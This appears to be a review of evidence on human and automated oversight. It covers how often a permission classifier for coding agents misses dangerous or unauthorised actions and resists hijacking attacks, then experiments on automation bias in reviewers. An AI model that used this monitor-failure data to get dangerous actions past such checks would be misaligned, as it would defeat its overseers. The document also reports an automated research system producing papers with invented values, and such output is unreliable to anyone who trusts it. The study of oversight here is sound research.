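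At the same hypothetical rate of dangerous actions, the two-stage classifier would reject just under 0.5% of all actions and catch 83% of the dangerous ones. Users of manual mode reject about 3% of prompts, but the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. These figures come from different people and different commands, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how a reviewer can reject much less often and still catch a much larger share of what is dangerous.

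Anthropic has improved the classifier since March, using some of the results of tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The tests used artificial attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use.

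### The checker against no checks at all

Measuring how much the checker improves on automatic acceptance requires comparing it with no checks, rather than with inattentive people. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The same model completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no checks and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

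Ji and colleagues also judged each action separately. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation and blocked 19.8% of the 111 permitted actions. It therefore blocked almost the same share of forbidden and permitted actions, as a reviewer who rejected at random would. It did better on the job-cancelling tasks, where it blocked 47% of the forbidden actions and 10.5% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the tasks so that the right and wrong targets were close neighbours. Their result applies to hard cases and to the version of the classifier that was running in April.

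Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, used a different set of 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% under auto mode. It also completed fewer tasks safely under auto mode (44.0%, against 57.4% with no approval step), because it more often refused or stopped to ask. On these figures, auto mode lost almost three safe completions for each harmful outcome it prevented, although a user could still have answered the agent's question and let it finish. The checker may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the runs without approval used the benchmark's own software, while the auto mode runs used Claude Code with an OpenAI model in place of the usual classifier.

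Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to test whether outsiders could hijack coding agents, with 720 attempts against each model. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Only 0.09% succeeded with no checker at all, so the models themselves resisted most of the attacks. In Codex, OpenAI's competing product, more attacks got past the model and were left for the checker to stop.

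| Test | Outcome | No checks | Automated checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, 128 tasks | Tasks completed safely | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 682 tasks | Tasks with a harmful outcome | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 682 tasks | Tasks completed safely | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude models | Successful attacks | 0.09% | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attacks | 19.03% | 5.83% |

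The checker helps in these tests, but the benefit ranges from slight to large, depending on the task and how cautious the agent already is.

### Harm in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in customers' actual work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A seven on the ten-point severity scale meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated seven or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level the company tested.

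These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the total number of harmful sessions also depends on how many were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode keeps its advantage only if the systems flagged its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so they may contain more for a safety system to flag. They also get more work done, which makes harm per session a somewhat unfair comparison.

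Users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised that auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work, which would raise the rate of serious harm in the manual group even if they reviewed well. People also did not review every command in the manual group, because many users have set rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt.

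The model's grades are another source of uncertainty. Random mistakes made equally often in both groups would tend to hide a real difference, but if the model graded the two kinds of session differently, it could create a false one. Anthropic did not publish a check of the grades against human judgment. Ji and colleagues, who also used a model as judge, had a person regrade 50 of its decisions, and the person agreed with the model on 44.

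The production figures point in the same direction as the tester experiment but are much weaker evidence. A trial that randomly assigned users to modes and counted harm in all their sessions would settle most of these doubts.

Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* like the company's own article, accepts that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks, and prefers to run agents where they can't access anything they could damage. No replication of the tester experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

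The 11% matters more if people respond to the checker by giving agents more to do. By the experiment's figures, a user of auto mode would have to face almost eight times as many dangerous commands as a user of manual mode for the same number to get through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Seven degrees of involvement in automated research

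Approving a command is a yes-or-no decision, but a reviewer of longer work can also tell the system what to change. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied how often reviewers did this in a system that carries out small machine-learning studies and writes papers about them. It works through 23 stages, from choosing a question to checking citations. The researchers ran the system on ten topics in each of seven modes and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark.

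| Mode | Where a reviewer steps in | Valid papers (of 10) | Average score | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Three late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | Six important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
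| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot did best by a wide margin, and reviewing every stage was barely better than reviewing three stages. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions help more than constant oversight.

However, no person took part in these reviews. The researchers wrote the interventions in advance and a script supplied them, so the experiment does not show how tired or overly trusting reviewers would perform. It tests how much good advice helps at different points, assuming the advice arrives. Most of the scripted interventions in Step-by-Step mode were plain approvals, which gave the system no new information.

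In one example of the advice's effect, the system had to compare methods of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, it wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had exactly zero error, so there was nothing to compare. The system's check for invented numbers did not flag the zeros because they were real measurements from a badly designed experiment. In CoPilot mode, the scripted advice was to confirm that the methods produced different results. The resulting paper reported real differences among nine methods and scored 8, compared with 4 for the Full-Auto paper.

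It is harder to explain why Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot. Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's decisions and, according to the paper, each mode received the same advice at the stages it covered. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added "noise without information". The difference could also be due to chance, since each mode ran once per topic and seven CoPilot papers passed against five for Step-by-Step. In a separate test, the researchers ran the fully automatic system three times on each topic and kept the best paper. The kept papers averaged 5.62, higher than every reviewed mode except CoPilot, but only three of the ten passed. When results vary this much between runs, small differences between modes are hard to interpret. The paper also reports the number of interventions inconsistently, as 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in one place and 19 and 29 in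 another.

The same study compared an automated checker with automatic acceptance. When the researchers turned off the check for invented numbers, the number of papers that passed rose from three to five. They then read the five by hand and found that three contained values that no experiment had produced.

### Default judgments with and without AI

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) compares real court reviewers working alone, the AI alone and both together. When someone sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, a court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect without a trial. Court staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and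 its attorneys have about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented them. In one random sample of 92 requests, six had such defects, and the court had rejected none of the six.

The researchers built an assistant that reads the case files and marks each of seven requirements as satisfied or not, with quotations from the documents. They trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. With the assistant, students' accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher and they took 25.9% less time, roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

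If the court simply accepted the assistant's answers, its accuracy would be that of the AI alone.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
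| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right 88% of the time, the AI alone 93% and the two together 94%. Most of the improvement over unaided review therefore came from the AI. Worledge and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the two together.

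The net gain was small even though the researchers report that the students caught most of the AI's mistakes. The AI made about seven mistakes per hundred decisions, so the students must have corrected at least four. But the final answers still contained about six mistakes per hundred, so the students must also have changed around three correct answers into wrong ones. They also relied too much on the AI in some cases, accepting a few wrong recommendations where unaided students had judged correctly.

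At 37 seconds per decision, the students spent about an hour for each correct answer beyond the AI's total. That hour may be well spent if it prevents an unlawful deduction from someone's wages. Its value also depends on which mistakes the students corrected. Students with the assistant rejected 17 of the 18 requests for more money than the complaint justified, while unaided students rejected 11. Of the 19 cases with a defective address, assisted students caught one fewer than unaided students.

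The students had more time and far less experience than court staff, and they had a checklist that the court does not normally use. They also used the assistant for only one session, which is too short to test whether months of mostly correct recommendations would make reviewers complacent. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could measure this effect.

### People and AI against the better of the two

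A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, so a fair test compares the combination with the better of the two. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made this comparison across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did significantly better than this in tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

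Those experiments are older than the systems in the other studies here, and an average over so many tasks is a poor guide to any particular one. The court study does not fit the pattern, since the AI was better than the students on all seven requirements, yet the combination was slightly better than the AI alone on six. One likely reason is that the assistant quoted its evidence. Checking a quoted payment date is much quicker than finding it in 55 pages of documents, so the reviewer has less need to guess whether the AI is right.

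The result also depends on who has the final say. In the Claude Code experiment, a person and a checker would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands if either could block a command. If the person could overrule the checker's blocks, and approved the same commands as the testers did, the two would have stopped only 137.

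## Experiments with wrong advice planted in front of reviewers

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may never have checked it, or may have checked it and still believed the machine. A count of missed errors, such as the one from the Claude Code testers, does not show which happened. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tried to tell the two apart in experiments, initially flight simulations, where the researchers decide what the machine gets wrong and when.

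### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, so the participants had to watch for them too. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

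After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine never changed were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Some of the unchanging routines were poor, so predictability alone may be enough to make people stop watching a machine. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the routine, and they caught failures very efficiently regardless of its reliability.

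Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributes complacency to divided attention, and these results fit that explanation. The review also concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome the problem. If divided attention is the cause, a developer who approves commands while working on something else is more likely to become complacent than a clerk whose only job is to check figures. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, so the results may not hold for a clerk who checks figures all day.

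### Silence and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on following an automated aid appeared in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka describes it in more detail in the NASA report. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

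Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The group totals imply that unaided students got almost all of the six events with wrong instructions right.

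Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 against 83.7. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student when it worked and caused about six when it failed, so it was worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevented. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the aided students' worse results when the aid failed as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

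On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy was not why they followed it. Students who thought it erred more often followed fewer of its wrong instructions, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people can have a low opinion of a machine and still leave the monitoring to it.

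Skitka then tested whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer. Seventy students imagined flying a plane after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and the stated reliabilities changed each time, for example to 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. They generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. A similar test with 69 students and an overheating car gave the same result. Since people weighed the two readings sensibly when they had both in front of them, Skitka concludes that the students in the earlier simulator experiment obeyed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges.

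The average covers some variation among students. In the engine scenario, many leaned towards the computer and many others towards the gauges. The scenarios also gave the exact reliability of each source, which reviewers of AI suggestions rarely know.

Another of Skitka's experiments had 144 students. Errors did not measurably fall when students worked in pairs rather than alone, were told that they must verify the messages, or saw the word "Verify" beside every message. Students who had learned in advance about the two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

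### Why people miss what they seldom find

A reviewer who looks at every suggestion may still miss errors because they are rare. The evidence comes from studies of visual search, or how people look for things in images, and most of these studies involved no automation. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for target objects in a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

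Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read only the 100 old mammograms, half with cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six.

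Expecting few cancers probably raised the radiologists' threshold for flagging one. They also flagged fewer healthy mammograms in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the laboratory), although this difference could be chance. The figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been slightly worse at telling cancerous from healthy mammograms in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

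*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many missed targets to haste, because people respond faster when targets are rare. They can put these misses right if they are allowed to change their answers. An undo button on an approval screen might therefore let reviewers fix some errors, provided they notice the mistake within seconds.

How often each type of error occurs may matter, as well as how often errors occur overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials of a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who regularly catches misread digits in an AI's output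 might overlook a kind of error that the AI makes once in a thousand suggestions. Improving the AI would then make each remaining error rarer and harder to catch.

### Radiologists and physicians with wrong advice

In medicine, the usual experiment shows reviewers a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

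| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, but little difference when they were correct. Very experienced radiologists presumably have firmer opinions of the image to weigh against a suggestion.

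The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop includes any help that the right advice gave. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms with no suggestion. The percentages in the right-hand column (19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%) may also understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist who rejected a suggestion but chose another wrong rating would still count as incorrect.

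In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), also described by Sánchez, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample is small, but the result resembles the cockpit case in which the aid gave no alert.

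In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half the physicians got the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

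Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the real recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got good advice. If the errors in the other cases did not affect those three, physicians got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

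That is a much better result than the radiologists', and the set-up offers some reasons. The physicians had about 12 minutes a case and other references to consult, and nobody made them look at the AI's recommendation. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. An untrained group might have done worse. (Qazi later ran a second trial, on nudges that might make physicians more careful.)

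### Evidence that the AI is wrong

In the experiments so far, reviewers judged each suggestion without learning whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), they saw the outcome of every decision. Across two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

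| | Experiment 1: "high" label | Experiment 1: "low" label | Experiment 2: "high" label | Experiment 2: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients that physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

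In the first experiment, physicians made the labels look right by following them. They treated more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of the "high" group recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. To discover that the labels were useless, a physician had to compare only the treated patients across the two groups. The labels also harmed patients, because an average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and roughly seven of those would have recovered with the drug but did not.

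That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug. Physicians still rated the useless drug at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the other. They had treated about twice as many patients in the "high" group, so they saw about twice as many recover after treatment, and they may have based their ratings on that number. Few probably had a good idea of how "high" patients did without the drug, since they left only six or seven of them untreated. Some may also have misread the scale and given the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That percentage was 70, and the rating for the "high" group was close to it in both experiments.

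In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither had a significant effect on how they treated the patients. The task was very artificial. The physicians had no warning that the AI was untested and no medical history to go on, so only the AI's label distinguished one patient from another.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

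*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports the heart-sound trial, which tested whether physicians notice when a good system breaks down. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

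Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others had to listen and give their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

Physicians' average accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block, where accepting every suggestion would have scored 90%, to 58% in the last. Once the AI's accuracy dropped, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its answer. In the last block every suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of wrong suggestions that physicians caught.

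Physicians could have noticed the problem from how often they disagreed with the AI. A physician who is right 80% of the time by ear should disagree with the AI on about a quarter of the recordings in the first block and 80% of those in the last. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Judging first did not protect people. In the last block, participants who committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's finished with 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of judging first, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is strong evidence against a large benefit in that block but only weak evidence of harm.

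The same group provides the best clue to why people gave in. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were about as accurate in the last block as in the others. Those answers were based on the same mismatched sounds and pictures, so the mismatch alone probably did not cause the drop. Participants were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. This differs from Skitka's explanation for the cockpit errors, because these participants had examined the evidence and formed an opinion before some of them abandoned it.

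The experiments do not support a single explanation for why people accept wrong advice. A student busy with a joystick may never look at the gauge, while a physician unsure about a faint murmur may listen carefully and still defer to the wrong advice.

### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that such results show the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A colleague or a textbook might have misled a physician just as badly. If so, the trial shows that bad advice harms diagnosis, and calling the effect "automation bias" wrongly attributes it to automation.

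The trial can't resolve this objection because both of its groups got their advice from an AI. To separate the explanations, an experiment needs a group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human expert. It also needs correct advice from each source and a group with no advice. Both sources should have the same stated accuracy, since otherwise people could reasonably give one more weight than the other.

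Suppose physicians score 75% without advice and 85% with right advice from either a colleague or an AI. If wrong advice from either source brings them down to 60%, then Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If wrong advice brings them down to 60% when it comes from a colleague and 50% when it comes from an AI, the extra ten points are automation bias. Physicians might also gain more from an AI's right advice than from a colleague's, and lose more from its wrong advice. They would then be giving the AI more weight in general, and whether that is a mistake depends on how often it is right.

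The existing evidence mostly supports the reply. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and others gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount either way. Vinas and colleagues had also run their experiments earlier on members of the public, without attributing the patient labels to an AI, and found the same pattern.

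The objection applies less clearly to errors of omission. When the cockpit aid stayed silent and the AI failed to mark a cancer, users had no false statement to believe. But when an aid normally announces every problem, its silence implies that there isn't one, and a human assistant's silence might be just as misleading. The right comparison would be with a human assistant who flags and misses the same events.

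The size of the effect matters more than its name to someone deciding whether to rely on human review. If a hospital replaces a junior doctor's draft reports with an AI's, a supervisor still checks them. If supervisors accept wrong drafts from both equally often, the safer source is the one that makes fewer or less harmful errors. Supervisors would then need a better way to tell good drafts from bad ones, whoever wrote them, rather than warnings to distrust computers.

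### What high rates of planted errors do to the results

In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than any system that an organisation would keep using.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct responses to wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, wrong instructions | 6% | 35% | Almost 100% with no aid |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 80% with right advice |
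| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 82% with right advice |
| Qazi and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | 50% | About 62% | About 90% with right advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 100% | 58% | 81% when 90% of the advice was right |

A high rate of planted errors exaggerates the overall damage. In the mammogram experiment, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the last 40 ratings right. If only 2% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have got more than 78% right.

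The effect on the catch rate is harder to predict. Frequent errors can make people more watchful, as the hospital study suggests. If reviewers of AI suggestions react the same way, the experiments overstate the share of errors they would catch at work. But participants may have to notice that errors are frequent before they become more watchful, and most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to help people find rare targets. Only one raised detection. It gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, and it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

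High error rates also make it a mistake to defer to the AI when doing so would otherwise be sensible. Suppose the AI's errors are unrelated to those of the physician who is right 80% of the time by ear. If the AI is right 96% of the time, as the participants had heard, it will be right in about 86% of their disagreements, and a physician who only wants the most likely answer should defer to it. But the AI's real average over the 40 recordings was 50%, and at that rate it will be right in only 20% of their disagreements. The physicians who deferred may have been reasoning well from a false figure, but the trial shows that they were slow to find out it was false.

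It also matters which suggestions researchers falsify. A real AI probably makes more of its mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. In the heart-sound trial, the researchers edited the AI's answers by hand and kept the recordings about equally difficult from one block to the next. Reviewers might catch fewer errors if the errors occurred mainly on the most ambiguous recordings. But nobody's health depended on the answers in these experiments, and a physician with a real patient may listen again.

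Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones would require each reviewer to check many more cases. Dratsch and colleagues showed each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. At an error rate of 2%, they would have needed 600 mammograms per person. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 50 cancers in the radiologists' ordinary work, and their figures imply that these were spread among roughly 7,000 other mammograms. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none said they had recognised one before then. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases to check how many cancers their radiologists miss.

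## Experiments on what helps reviewers catch errors

Reviewers catch some kinds of wrong suggestion far more often than others, and small changes to the review step can affect how many they catch. Beck and colleagues studied both in the emissions task, with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers used the first three to give a good or bad impression of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, where four of the proposed figures were wrong and three were right.

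### Errors that people catch and errors they miss

Participants rejected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of the figures that broke the task's rules, which were at the bottom of every screen and required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount.

Participants did worse than chance on the figures that broke the rules, and even worse on a correct figure for BlackBerry, which 79% rejected. Companies can calculate their emissions from purchased electricity using either the average for the local grid or their own contracts with suppliers, and participants had to understand this difference to see that the figure was right.

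Participants spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a correct one (55 seconds). Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The slower participants also rejected more correct figures. Extra time probably helps people catch a misread digit, but it does little for someone who doesn't understand the rules.

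Because of these differences, the catch rate can fall when the AI improves, even if the reviewer works as before. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 figures, 40 from picking the wrong cell and 10 from breaking the rules. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would catch about 34 of them, or 68%. If a new version never picks the wrong cell but still breaks the rules ten times, reviewers would catch about three of the ten, or 31%. The catch rate would be lower even though about 7 errors would get through instead of 16.

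### Making people type in the right answer

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and describe the result as a sign that people avoid extra work.

But overall accuracy did not fall: it was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Since there were four wrong figures for every three correct ones, accuracy could stay level only if the share of correct figures that people rejected fell by a third more percentage points than the share of wrong figures they caught. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at telling correct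 ones from wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct figure.

An organisation that cares mainly about missed errors should avoid making rejection harder than acceptance. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the figures and a different group correct the ones the first group rejects.

### Attitudes, bonuses and first impressions

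Attitudes to AI predicted participants' performance better than demographics did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views rejected more figures, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

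Suspicion is more useful when over half of the figures are wrong, as they were in the seven measured tables. If suspicion raises a reviewer's rejection rate by ten percentage points for both wrong and correct figures, their accuracy on those tables rises by 1.4 points. If only 5% of figures were wrong, the same change would lower accuracy by nine points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sceptics would be better at reviewing an AI that is usually right. Beck and colleagues raise a reasonable concern that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they check their own systems.

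Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The most accurate 10% of participants could earn an extra £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee, an average of about seven pence per participant. A larger bonus might have worked better, but no payment can help people who are already doing their best and don't understand the rules.

The AI's early performance also had little effect. Participants were about equally accurate on the next seven figures whether the first three were all right or all wrong. They may have judged each table separately, or they may not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial also did not notice that their AI had become less reliable.

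### Giving a reason for every decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a different kind of extra work. Students in a university data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. A language model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third misinterpreted the possible results, and the fourth proposed a structure that did not suit a proposal.

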